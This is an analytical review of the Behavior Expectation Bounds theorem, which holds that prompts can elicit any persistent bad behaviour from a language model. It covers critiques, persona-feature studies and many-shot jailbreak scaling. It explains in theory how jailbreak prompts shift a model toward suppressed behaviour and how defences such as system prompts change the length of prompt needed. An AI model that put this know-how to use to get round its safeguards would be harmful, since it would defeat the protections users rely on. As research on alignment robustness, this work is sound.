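# Reception and critique of the Behavior Expectation Bounds argument that language models cannot be fully aligned

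## What the 2023 paper assumes and proves

Behavior Expectation Bounds (BEB) is a mathematical framework for studying whether a large language model can stay well behaved whatever text a user gives it. A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. It learns them in pretraining, from huge collections of writing that include insults, falsehoods and dangerous advice. Developers then try to suppress the unwanted behaviour, which is called alignment. Their leading method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to give answers that people prefer. It works imperfectly, and users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a safety-trained model to do what its developers trained it not to do.

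In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argued that jailbreaks are more than a flaw that better training will remove. They proved, under stated assumptions, that if training leaves any trace of a bad behaviour in a model, some prompt will bring it out, and that the prompt need not be long.

### Authors and versions

Yotam Wolf and Noam Wies of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who are equal first authors, released the first preprint on 21 April 2023 with Amnon Shashua, also of the Hebrew University, and Yoav Levine, then at AI21 Labs. Oshri Avnery, thanked in the preprint for comments, later became the fifth author, and the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024. The note announcing the preprint, *A Theoretical Framework for Analyzing (Mis)-Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023),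 which carries Levine's name, explains that a prompt "more typical" of a model's ill-behaved parts gives those parts more weight.

The proof grew out of "The Learnability of In-Context Learning", which Wies, Levine and Shashua posted in 2023, shortly before the alignment paper (dblp, *Yoav Levine*). In-context learning is a model's adjustment to examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The earlier paper analysed how these examples single out one of the many tasks covered in a model's pretraining. BEB replaces the tasks with types of behaviour and drops the earlier paper's assumption that the pieces of a prompt are approximately independent.

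The claim became more careful between versions. The April 2023 abstract said the proof covered "any behavior that has a finite probability" of appearing. The later abstract added "within the limits of this framework" before those words. The preprint also gave the length of the misaligning prompt only up to unstated constants, while the final version, of June 2024, gives an explicit formula. In the main text, a theorem about choosing among several answers replaced one about personas, the characters that a model can imitate. Because the final version is more exact, the argument is best judged by its definitions.

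### Scores and mixtures

For each behaviour, such as politeness, BEB uses a function B that gives every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A sentence can score well on one behaviour and badly on another. One of the paper's examples, "I kindly suggest that you stop trying to quit smoking", is polite but unhelpful. The framework takes these scores as ground truth, though Wolf and colleagues concede that real behaviours are harder to define and that scoring them is often ambiguous.

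A model's score for a behaviour is then an average. B_P is the expected score of a sentence drawn from the model's probability distribution P, and B_P(x) is the expected score of the next sentence after a prompt x. Alignment means raising this average. For a negative number γ no lower than −1, the model is "γ-prompt-misalignable" if, for every positive margin ε, however small, some prompt x makes B_P(x) fall below γ + ε.

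This definition covers only the next sentence, so a long harmful answer would need a score for larger blocks of text, with different numerical constants. It also assumes that only the prompt changes after training. In their ICML slides, Wolf and colleagues limit the conclusion to models with frozen weights and suggest that activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs, might remedy the weakness.

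The central modelling step is the mixture decomposition. It writes the model's distribution as a weighted sum of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

A model's distribution can always be split this way. Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as code repositories, forums and encyclopedias, and one can treat the model as a weighted sum of the distributions those sources induce, then group the badly behaved ones into P₋ and the rest into P₊. The equation by itself is therefore a weak assumption, and the theorem depends on further conditions on the two components.

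It matters that the equation describes whole texts. It is as if an author were chosen at random at the start, the bad one with probability α, and then wrote everything. Every sentence so far is therefore evidence about which author is at work. If the author were chosen again before each sentence, the prompt would carry no information about who writes next, and the probability of the bad author would stay at α.

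### How a prompt shifts the weights

The calculation is ordinary Bayesian updating, which revises the weights of rival hypotheses according to how well each predicted the text seen so far. Let x be the prompt and y a possible next sentence. The probability of y after x is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of x:

P(y | x) = [αP₋(x)P₋(y | x) + (1 − α)P₊(x)P₊(y | x)] / [αP₋(x) + (1 − α)P₊(x)]

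This is again a weighted sum of the two components, each now continuing from x, but with new weights. The weight on the bad component is

w(x) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − α)/α) · (P₊(x)/P₋(x))]

With an empty prompt the likelihood ratio P₊(x)/P₋(x) is 1 and the weight is simply α. If the bad component was much likelier than the good one to have produced x, the ratio is close to zero and w(x) is close to 1. The same fact is easier to use as odds:

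odds on P₋ after x = [α/(1 − α)] · [P₋(x)/P₊(x)]

So α sets only the starting odds, and a prompt can overcome any starting odds above zero if it is sufficiently more probable under P₋ than under P₊. Nothing so far guarantees that such prompts exist, or that P₋ still behaves badly when given one.

### Alpha, beta and gamma

Alpha is the prior weight, the share of the bad component before any prompt. The theorem's only condition on alpha is that it be greater than zero.

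Beta measures how distinguishable P₋ is from P₊. Its definition uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the divergence is the average of log(P₋(s)/P₊(s)) over next sentences s drawn from P₋, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊ if, for every number n, after n sentences drawn from P₋, the divergence between the two components' distributions over the next sentence is on average greater than β. This means that however much text has come before, each further sentence typical of the bad component adds at least β, on the logarithmic scale, to the evidence that the text came from that component. An appendix weakens this condition by letting the divergence shrink as a power of the prompt's length, which gives a different formula for how long the prompt must be.

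Gamma is an upper bound on the bad component's own score: sup B_P₋(x) ≤ γ < 0, where the supremum runs over all prompts x. P₋ must therefore score at or below γ after every possible prompt, including a reprimand, a change of subject or a page of polite text. A component with positive weight that meets this condition is a persistent bad component. Critics have pressed hardest on whether real models contain one.

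The theorem needs this condition. Reweighting makes P₋ dominate the mixture, but if P₋ could produce polite text after some prompts, its dominance would not guarantee rudeness.

### Theorem 1

Under these conditions, and under the heading "alignment impossibility", Wolf and colleagues prove that the model is γ-prompt-misalignable by a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences, with natural logarithms. The proof is short. Divergences add up along a text, so for n sentences drawn from P₋ the average of log(P₋(x)/P₊(x)) exceeds nβ. An average above nβ requires at least one text that itself exceeds nβ, and that text serves as the prompt. A separate lemma bounds the gap between the whole model's score after x and the bad component's score after x by

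2 · ((1 − α)/α) · (P₊(x)/P₋(x))

Once the likelihood ratio P₊(x)/P₋(x) is below αε/4, the gap is below ε. The bad component scores at most γ, so the model scores less than γ + ε. Solving e^(−nβ) = αε/4 for n gives the stated length.

Suppose training has reduced the bad component's weight to α = 10⁻⁸, and β = 5. If each sentence of the prompt adds exactly β to the log-odds of the bad component, it multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. The last column below assumes that the bad component always scores −1 and the good one always +1.

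| Sentences in the prompt | Odds on P₋ | Share of P₋ | Model's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00000001 | 0.000001% | +1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0000015 | 0.00015% | +1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00022 | 0.02% | +1.00 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 3.2% | +0.94 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 83% | −0.66 |
| 5 | 720 | 99.9% | −1.00 |

The first three sentences barely change the model's behavior, but between the third and the fifth it shifts almost completely to bad behavior. With ε = 0.01, the formula also gives five sentences (4.9, rounded up). These inputs are reasonable given the paper's measurements on Llama models, which put log 1/α between 18 and 30 (it is 18.4 here) and β between 5 and 20.

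Because the guaranteed length depends on the logarithm of α, reducing α further gains the developer little. Cutting it by another factor of ten thousand, to 10⁻¹², raises the length from 4.9 sentences to 6.7. Changes in β have a larger effect because the whole expression is divided by it. If the training that brought α down to 10⁻¹² also sharpened the contrast between good and bad text, raising β from 5 to 10, the length would fall to 3.4 sentences. The model would be far less likely to misbehave unprompted, but a shorter prompt would be enough to make it misbehave. Wolf and colleagues conjectured in the preprint that RLHF does something like this, reasoning that training a model to prefer good sentences to bad ones also teaches it to tell them apart. This remains a conjecture in the final version.

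The formula gives an upper bound on the prompt length needed to misalign a model. A misaligning prompt exists at that length, but shorter ones may exist too. The preprint nevertheless presented limits on the length of interactions as a way to avoid undesired behaviour, which does not follow from an upper bound. The final version says only that such limits "may serve as guardrails in theory", and its appendix acknowledges that shorter misaligning prompts could exist.

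Theorem 1 is also an existence result. Its proof draws the prompt from P₋, which nobody can isolate inside a real model, so the paper's experiments use a stand-in. A further theorem in the appendix adds a limit, σ², on how much the log-likelihood ratio varies per sentence, and shows that most sufficiently long texts drawn from P₋ will misalign the model. These texts must be roughly twice as long as the prompt in Theorem 1, or longer if the variance is large.

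### System prompts, conversations and best-of-n

The remaining theorems apply the same analysis to common defences. Theorem 2 covers a protective system prompt, which the developer places before the user's text. The user's text has to outweigh the evidence that the system prompt's sentences provide for P₊, so the guaranteed length rises linearly with the length of the system prompt. The result holds only with high probability, and it needs stronger assumptions than Theorem 1. For instance, the average evidence that a good sentence carries must have an upper limit, and the bad component must be more likely than the good one to produce any given bad sentence.

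In a conversation, the model's own replies have the same effect. An aligned model will probably answer an early provocation well. Its answer then becomes part of the text that both components continue, which moves the odds back towards P₊. Theorem 3 shows that misalignment remains possible, but the user must add text roughly in proportion to what the model has written. The preprint also concluded that, conversely, a model misaligned by a long prompt stays misaligned until the conversation is about as long as that prompt.

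Theorem 4 covers best-of-n sampling, in which the system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest behaviour score. An attacker must make bad answers so probable that even the best of n is likely to be bad. This adds log n inside the brackets of Theorem 1, which lengthens the guaranteed prompt by (log n)/β sentences. With β = 5 and n = 1,000, the increase is about 1.4 sentences.

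## Does a language model contain a persistent bad component?

All the theorems require a persistent bad component, P₋, which has positive weight and keeps behaving badly whatever text came before. An early dispute about the paper arose from a misreading of this condition.

### The exchange on LessWrong

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed the preprint in a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many people debate the risks of AI. He first objected that the abstract stated the result for any behaviour of finite probability without mentioning the assumptions behind it. He thought the claim could not be true in full generality, and he offered a model for which Theorem 1 itself seemed to fail.

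Shah's model can write only three sentences, A, B and C, and only C is bad. It writes A 80% of the time, whatever the prompt. The other 20% of the time, it writes C if there is no text yet and B otherwise. Shah took P₊ to be a component that always writes A, and P₋ to be one that writes C first and B from then on. The two components never write the same sentence, so they are distinguishable for any finite β, and P₋ scores −1 on an empty prompt. If the theorem required only these two properties, some prompt would have to push the whole model's score towards −1. No prompt does, because the model can write C only at the start, and then only 20% of the time.

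Another commenter found the mistake. The definition limits the supremum of P₋'s score, which is the highest value over all prompts, but Shah had read it as the infimum, the lowest. He thought the bad component needed to misbehave after some prompt, when it has to misbehave after every one. His P₋ fails this requirement because it is bad once and good from then on. After any prompt, it writes B, which scores +1. Shah agreed and marked the counterexample as wrong.

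The correction did not persuade him. As he now understood the theorem, if bad answers are always possible and a prompt can always supply evidence for them, then a prompt can make them probable. He felt he had learned nothing from it. This seems a fair judgment of the claim that a misaligning prompt exists, but less fair to the formula for the prompt's length. Few people would guess without the algebra that when a behaviour is made ten thousand times rarer, an attacker might need only two more sentences to produce it.

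A longer comment in the same thread argued that the result depends mostly on the mixture decomposition. If P₋ is also always bad, the decomposition implies that each text either is or is not written by a hidden bad author, and that the model infers which from the prompt by Bayesian updating. Shah's counterexample violates the decomposition condition as well, because his model writes A followed by B with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while neither of his two authors ever writes that sequence.

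The same commenter still saw some value in the paper because its theorem gives a mathematical form to arguments about the "Waluigi effect", the idea that training a model to play a well-behaved character also makes the opposite character easier to call up. People who discuss the effect often talk as if the model were doing this kind of inference, and the theorem applies if they are right about that.

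### Models that ignore the prompt or change character

The commenter considered a model that ignores its prompt and makes each sentence bad independently with probability α, so its first n sentences are all bad with probability αⁿ. If the model contained a component with weight w that produced only bad sentences, that component would contribute w to this probability for every n, so w could not exceed αⁿ for any n. With α at 1%, w is at most 10⁻¹⁰ for five sentences and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for fifty. Because this limit approaches zero as n grows, w must be 0, which means the model has no such component.

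Theorem 1's condition is slightly weaker, because P₋ can produce some good sentences as long as its average score stays at or below γ. If every sentence scores −1 or +1 and γ is −0.5, at least three quarters of P₋'s sentences must be bad in the long run. The prompt-ignoring model's share of bad sentences settles at α. If α is below 75%, the probability that this model produces a text that is at least three-quarters bad approaches zero as the text gets longer, so the weight of any such component must again be zero.

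This model shows a bad behaviour with positive probability, but no prompt can make the behaviour more likely. It refutes the sentence in the first abstract that Shah objected to, but not Theorem 1, because it does not meet the theorem's conditions.

Real models read only a limited amount of text, and Wolf and colleagues note that the definitions can be restricted to prompts that fit. The weight then need not be exactly zero, but it must still be extremely small. With α at 1% and room for 100 sentences, an always-bad component can have a weight of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Each bad sentence in the prompt multiplies the component's odds by about 100, so the odds become even only when the prompt is full. The theorem's formula gives a required prompt length of slightly more than 100 sentences.

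A model that can switch character midway through a text better matches how people write. Suppose that a bad sentence follows a good one (or opens the text) with probability 0.1%, and follows another bad one with probability 90%. The probability that the first n sentences are all bad is 0.001 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which also shrinks to zero as n grows, so no always-bad author can have positive weight. The lenient reading fails too, because only about 1% of this model's sentences are bad in the long run, and any negative γ would require more than half.

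A single bad sentence in the prompt takes the switching model's score from almost +1 to −0.8. A model can therefore lack a persistent bad component and still be very easy to misalign. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for misalignment but not necessary. However, no prompt can push the switching model's score below −0.8, and one good sentence restores it. In BEB, offsetting the evidence from a long bad prompt takes a comparable amount of good text.

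The later abstract adds the qualification "within the limits of this framework", which partly answers Shah's first complaint, whatever the reason for adding it. The published ICML version keeps the phrase but still does not list the assumptions. In the next sentence, Wolf and colleagues write without qualification that any alignment process that weakens an undesired behaviour "but does not remove it altogether" is unsafe against adversarial prompts. The prompt-ignoring model is also a counterexample to that claim.

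In an earlier version of the paper, the definitions required P₋ and P₊ to remain distinguishable after any text. For Theorem 1, the final version requires this only after text generated by P₋, which is a much weaker condition. Both versions require P₋ to behave badly after every prompt.

### The appeal to training sources

In appendix A.1, Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture by arguing that the sources of the training data can always be sorted into bad and good. Some decomposition certainly exists, and one can be constructed without reference to sources. Let P₋ be the distribution of the model's texts that open with a bad sentence, and P₊ the distribution of all the others. Any model that sometimes opens badly can be divided this way, with α equal to the probability of a bad opening. But like the P₋ in Shah's counterexample, this one may produce a bad first sentence and then text as good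 as the model's usual output.

Real sources are unlikely to meet the persistence condition either. A forum notorious for abuse also contains apologies, technical questions and moderator notices. After a page of courteous text, the forum's text distribution would probably continue courteously, since the threads that resemble the prompt are the courteous ones. Pooling many bad sources makes persistence even less likely, because the pool is itself a mixture, and the Bayesian updating that BEB relies on would shift weight toward the politest source after a polite prompt.

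RLHF also complicates the argument from sources, which describes a model that matches its training text. The paper is mainly about models that have since gone through alignment training. The argument would still apply if that training only reduced the weights of the bad sources and did not change how each source continues a text. The training might instead change the continuations, so that a refusal becomes likely after a string of insults. Bad text would then still have some positive probability, but no component would keep producing it.

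This gap is easy to miss because the paper's main text first limits the ill-behaved component's score only without a prompt, B_P₋ ≤ γ. A later definition extends the limit to every prompt. The argument from sources gives some support to the first condition but hardly any to the second.

The argument can be partly rescued, because the proof of Theorem 1 uses less than the definition requires. It applies the persistence condition only once, to the prompt it builds from P₋'s own text, so P₋ only has to stay bad after that text, however it responds to polite text. This is far more believable, since a thread with ten abusive posts will probably get another. The character-switching model meets the weaker condition with γ = −0.8, and the prompt-ignoring model correctly fails it.

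The weakened assumption is that some text strongly favours the bad component and that the component stays bad after that text. This nearly states the conclusion, which makes Shah's complaint that the theorem is uninformative harder to answer. The weakening also helps less with Theorem 2, where P₋ has to remain bad after a protective system prompt followed by bad text.

Wolf and colleagues also looked for the two components inside Llama models. For 100 behaviours, they gave 7- and 13-billion-parameter models statements that displayed either the desired or the undesired version, and trained a classifier on the models' internal representations of those statements. It distinguished the two kinds with an average accuracy of about 95% in both models. This is good evidence that the models encode the difference, but a model would have to encode it to avoid bad statements, so the result is weak evidence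 that any part of the model persists in making them. In the same appendix, they try to derive a mixture from these clusters of representations, but they split the distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word) at one point in a text, while the updating argument needs a split over whole texts.

### What distinguishability adds

The value of β is a separate question, because two components could both exist and still be hard to tell apart. Appendix A.2 supports the assumption of a fixed minimum divergence per sentence with a measurement. Wolf and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B chat, standing in for P₊, with a copy they had tuned to make disagreeable statements, and the divergence stayed at or above roughly 20 per sentence as the prompt grew. In another experiment, the divergence between the same chat model and a badly behaved copy fell towards zero because the chat model came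 to behave like the copy. Wolf and colleagues formatted the copy's training text differently in the two experiments, and chose the format in the first so that the chat model would resist misalignment and could serve as P₊. The first experiment therefore shows that a β of about 20 is possible for a pair of opposed models, but it did not measure two components within one model.

Appendix I relaxes the assumption by letting the divergence shrink as β/|s|^η, where |s| is the number of sentences so far and η lies between 0 and 1. The total evidence then grows more slowly but still without limit. With α = 10⁻⁸, ε = 0.01 and β = 5, Theorem 1 guarantees a prompt of five sentences. If the evidence from the k-th sentence is instead 5/√k, the prompt needs ten sentences. If it is 5/k, just outside the range the appendix allows, 74 are enough. If it is 5/k², the total never passes about 8.2, which is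 less than the 24.4 the proof requires, so this method of proof fails.

A misaligning prompt exists even then, provided that P₋ is persistent. As a text drawn from P₋ gets longer, the evidence for P₋ either grows without limit, in which case P₋ comes to dominate the mixture, or levels off. It can level off only if P₊ comes to predict the same next sentences as P₋, which means that P₊ also produces bad behavior.

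One can make this exact without using β at all. Since P contains αP₋, every text is at least α times as probable under P as under P₋, so log(P₋(x)/P(x)) never exceeds log(1/α). For texts of n sentences drawn from P₋, that caps the total KL divergence between P₋ and the whole model. The total is a sum of n terms, one for each sentence, so at least one term is no larger than log(1/α)/n. Some prompt x of fewer than n sentences therefore brings the two distributions over the next sentence at least that close. Pinsker's inequality, which converts a KL divergence into a limit on differences in probability, then gives

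|B_P(x) − B_P₋(x)| ≤ √(2 log(1/α)/n)

P₋ scores at most γ, so any n above 2 log(1/α)/ε² yields a prompt after which the model scores below γ + ε.

Beta thus affects the length of the guaranteed misaligning prompt, but not whether one is guaranteed to exist, which depends only on persistence. With α = 10⁻⁸ and ε = 0.01, the bound without β is about 370,000 sentences, compared with five when β is 5. With ε = 0.5, the bound without β is still nearly 150 sentences. A developer who could make good and bad text hard to tell apart might make the guaranteed prompt too long for a model to read, although shorter misaligning prompts could still exist.

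### Single sentences and long answers

In *Mission Impossible*, a statistical analysis of jailbreaks, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) model language models as producing longer fragments of text, and contrast this with earlier theory that treats them as "single sentence generators". The criticism applies to BEB, which scores only the next sentence, whereas a jailbreak that matters usually produces more than one.

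In appendix A.3, Wolf and colleagues reply that the unit of text can be a paragraph instead. For some purposes this change is unnecessary. In a true mixture, a single component generates the whole text, so once a prompt has raised the share of P₋ to 99.9%, a twenty-sentence answer comes entirely from P₋ with probability 99.9%. Its average score per sentence will be very close to γ or lower.

The objection is stronger if the bad component is not persistent. After one bad sentence, the character-switching model writes another with probability 90%, but the next twenty sentences are all bad only about 12% of the time. A proof about its next sentence would therefore be a poor guide to its longer answers.

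Averaging scores over sentences also misses some harms. Each step in a set of dangerous instructions can be innocuous on its own, in which case only a score for the whole answer would reflect the danger. But scoring whole answers also changes the persistence condition, because P₋ would then have to respond to every possible prompt with an answer complete enough to count as harmful.

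## What persona and many-example evidence shows

BEB's mixture builds on an idea already circulating in early 2023, that a language model can imitate many kinds of speaker and the prompt selects among them. Wolf and colleagues drew on Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) and the LessWrong post that named the Waluigi effect. Andreas argued that models infer what sort of agent produced a text and continue it accordingly.

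### Characters that pretend

Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, described a model's output as a "superposition" of characters whose weights the prompt updates in a roughly Bayesian way. A chatbot that has been polite so far might be playing a sincerely polite character or a rude one who is pretending, which Nardo calls a luigi and a waluigi after the rival Nintendo characters. Both are likely to reply politely, so another polite reply barely changes the weights, but a luigi almost never replies rudely, so a single rude reply removes him. Nardo therefore conjectured that long conversations settle permanently on the waluigi, and pointed to published examples in which Microsoft's early Bing chatbot turned hostile and stayed hostile.

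A commenter objected that polite replies are also evidence for the luigi. Suppose the luigi always writes A, the waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of 50%. Every A doubles the odds on the luigi. The chance that a B ever appears is 50%, but Nardo's argument requires 100%. Other commenters defended the conjecture, arguing that a model reads only a limited amount of text. If it reads only the last ten replies, the waluigi's weight never falls below 1/1025, so a B will eventually appear. Nardo agreed that a short memory favours the waluigi, but conceded that the switch is not inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

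A waluigi stays polite as long as the pretence lasts, so it is not a persistent bad component. At best it meets the weaker condition that the proof of Theorem 1 uses, staying bad after bad text. Nardo also expected ordinary conversation to drift towards bad behaviour by itself, whereas in BEB the model's own good replies strengthen P₊. The theorem therefore does not support Nardo's conjecture, although both start from the same picture.

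### Persona features inside models

In 2023 the evidence for personas came mostly from what models wrote, but researchers have since looked for them in models' internal activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines how training a model on one narrow kind of bad output makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. The researchers applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates internal activity into individual features, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The feature that most strongly steered the model towards misalignment activated on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Among jailbreak prompts, it activated most strongly on those that recast the assistant as a different character.

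In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features in aligned models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models returned the rate almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

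A related method uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) computes one for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B by subtracting the model's average internal activity during non-altruistic responses from its average during altruistic ones. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extends the approach to 240 traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the activity along such a vector at the last token of a prompt predicts how strongly the response will show the trait.

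These results partly support BEB. Models do learn representations of bad characters from pretraining text, and a prompt can activate them before the answer begins. But a feature can be partly active, and several can be active together, while BEB assigns each whole text to one of two authors. The features' origin is also a reason to doubt that a bad persona persists once active, since a villain's speech in a novel ends and the narrator resumes.

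### The experiments on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested their predictions on Llama 2 13B chat, an RLHF-trained model from Meta. They acknowledge that "there is no natural way to extract" the true components from a model, so they again used a badly behaved copy of the chat model as a stand-in for P₋ and generated the prompts with it. After each sentence of a prompt, they sampled 32 replies from the original chat model and judged by hand whether each reply's first sentence was good or bad.

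If the chat model were a mixture containing the copy, the KL divergence between the two should start near log(1/α), fall by about β with each sentence, and approach zero after log(1/α)/β sentences. Fitting a straight line to the first three sentences gave a ratio of about 3 for disagreeable behaviour, close to the number of sentences it took for the chat model's replies to turn bad. A protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

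In the separate comparison that gave a β of about 20, the divergence stayed below about 30 per sentence. If both figures held for real components, each sentence of a system prompt would add about 1.5 sentences to the main term of Theorem 2's guaranteed length.

The experimenters also ran the convergence test on the pretrained Llama 2 13B, which has no alignment training. It produced bad replies after a single sentence, when the chat model was still giving only good ones. The fitted β was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the value from the same kind of fit for the chat model. They base their conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from good behaviour on this gap.

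The factor of five is weak evidence about the effect of RLHF because the prompts for the two models had different formats. In the format used for the pretrained model, the chat model did not turn bad at all. The factor therefore mixes the effects of RLHF and formatting, and the experiment cannot separate them.

The fine-tuned stand-ins limit the rest of the results too. Wolf and colleagues argue that a stand-in should resemble the true component if the original model had learned from similar text. That may be right about tone and content, but the stand-in keeps producing bad text because they trained it on nothing else. The experiment shows that a few sentences of sustained bad text can make an RLHF-trained model produce more of it. The same would happen with the character-switching model, which has no persistent bad component.

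### The Bayesian scaling law

Anil and colleagues, in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), found that safety-trained models become more likely to show a suppressed behaviour as the number of examples of it in the prompt grows into the hundreds. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, asked whether Bayesian updating could predict the shape of that growth. Their law gives the probability of the next example of a task after n examples:

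[ρp^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ)q^(Kn+1)] / [ρp^(Kn) + (1 − ρ)q^(Kn)]

ρ is the task's prior weight, p is the probability of a typical example if the task is the right one, and q is its probability under the alternatives. K measures how much the model learns from each example. Each example multiplies the odds on the task by (p/q)^K, so ρ corresponds to BEB's α, and K·log(p/q) corresponds to a constant β. Arora and colleagues don't cite the BEB paper, but they cite the earlier work on in-context learning that BEB's proof builds on.

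They first trained small models, of up to 114 million parameters, on equal amounts of artificial text from five random generators. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should have been. The Bayesian law's main advantage was in prediction. It had the smallest error when they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the data and extrapolated. The table gives errors as a fraction of the average probability. The logistic and bounded curves level off at both ends, and the logistic one is a function of the logarithm of n.

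| Curve | Artificial text, all data | Artificial text, extrapolated | Real models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |

The figures for real models are averages over seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The tests covered reasoning questions, personality questionnaires and a set of harmful requests. The Bayesian law fit slightly worse than the logistic curve, a statistically significant difference, while its lead over the two power laws was not significant. Its error ranged from 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.29 for Gemma 2B.

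The comparison most relevant to BEB is between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior on the harmful requests and on the three personality traits tested. But with enough examples, the posterior weight on these behaviours rose to its ceiling in both versions. Arora and colleagues conclude that the training changed how readily the model starts a behaviour but left its ability to learn the behaviour from examples largely intact.

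This agrees with half of the RLHF conjecture, that alignment training lowers α, but gives no similar support to the other half, that β rises. The evidence also comes from a single pair of models from 2024, and the posterior is a parameter of a fitted curve rather than something observed inside the model.

The experiments on artificial text show that further training can do more than lower a prior. Arora and colleagues trained the small models to favour one of the five generators. With supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the wanted output, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured generator once training passed a threshold, and larger models needed more training to reach it. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, the models also became worse at reproducing all five generators, including the favoured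 one. Every curve in the table fitted less well as DPO went on. In BEB's terms, DPO altered the components as well as their weights, so a guarantee computed from the old components would no longer apply.

### Steep and gradual curves

If β is constant, the log-odds on the bad component rise in a straight line, so its probability follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near zero, climbs quickly and levels off. Getting from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/β sentences, or less than one if β is 5. A power law has no such turning point, because the negative log-probability of the behaviour falls as a power of the number of examples, quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

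Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed a curve between the two. They keep Bayesian updating but discount the evidence. The log-odds after N examples are then b + cN^(1−η), where b reflects the prior, c the strength of the evidence and η the discount. (They write α for the discount, which is unrelated to BEB's α.) In the table below, the first two columns start from a prior of 0.01% and reach even odds after about 41 examples. The power-law column matches the first column's probability at one example.

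| Examples | Constant evidence | Discounted evidence (η = 0.5) | Power law (exponent 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 6% |
| 40 | 43% | 46% | 24% |
| 80 | 99.98% | 97% | 37% |
| 320 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Bigelow and colleagues tested their equation on five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, using up to 128 example yes-or-no questions answered in character. On held-out data, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. The equation also predicted how many examples would make the persona more likely than not, and it worked for Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

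Their paper does not cite BEB either, but its discount has the same form as the relaxed distinguishability condition in BEB's appendix I. The discount changes how much a developer gains by suppressing a behaviour. If training lowers the prior in the table from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the number of examples needed for even odds doubles from 41 to 83 with constant evidence, but quadruples to about 165 with η at 0.5.

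It is not yet clear which shape is right. Arora and colleagues obtained similar errors whether they assumed constant evidence or a power law, and Bigelow and colleagues built in the discount because earlier studies had reported power laws. The Llama 2 experiments showed a fast change within a few sentences, as a large constant β predicts. But they used whole sentences written by a model trained for the purpose, and each sentence probably carries far more evidence than a one-word questionnaire answer.

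### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

A curve can fit well even if the model does nothing like Bayesian updating. Because other curves fit equally well, Arora and colleagues say only that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with their results.

A stricter test of whether in-context learning is Bayesian uses the martingale property, which every Bayesian learner must have when the order of the examples carries no information. Suppose a prompt lists draws from an unknown source, and the model then generates the next few draws itself. Those draws add no information about the source, so although a particular continuation may change the model's forecast, the average forecast over all possible continuations should stay the same. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models for this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations and concluded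 that their in-context learning is not Bayesian.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) proposes a compromise in which models match Bayesian predictions on average but not in each case. This would be consistent with the results of Bigelow and colleagues, whose equation fits averages of model behaviour better than it fits the raw data. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) compares transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with exact Bayesian predictions. The transformers came close to the exact predictions, but they had to be larger and needed more training when parts of the source's structure were hidden. The paper cautions that equally accurate predictions do not establish that a network computes a posterior.

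Theorem 1 does not depend on the results of these tests. The reweighting formula holds for any mixture over whole texts, even one that fails the martingale test, because P₋ and P₊ can themselves depend on order. The violations are more of a problem for the scaling law, which treats examples as independent draws from a fixed source.

They also rule out the best argument for a persistent bad component. If a model treated the sentences of a text as interchangeable, however long the text, Bruno de Finetti's theorem would make its distribution a mixture of fixed sources, each producing every sentence independently of the earlier ones. Any bad sources with positive total weight would then form a persistent bad component. A model that violates the martingale property does not treat its examples as interchangeable, so another argument is needed to show that it has such a component.

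## Does the theorem show that alignment is impossible or only brittle?

The BEB theorem fits the claim that alignment is brittle better than the stronger claim that alignment is impossible because some prompt will undo any training. If alignment is brittle, a model can behave well for almost everyone and still fail against someone who searches for the right prompt. Even this weaker claim applies only to models with a persistent bad component.

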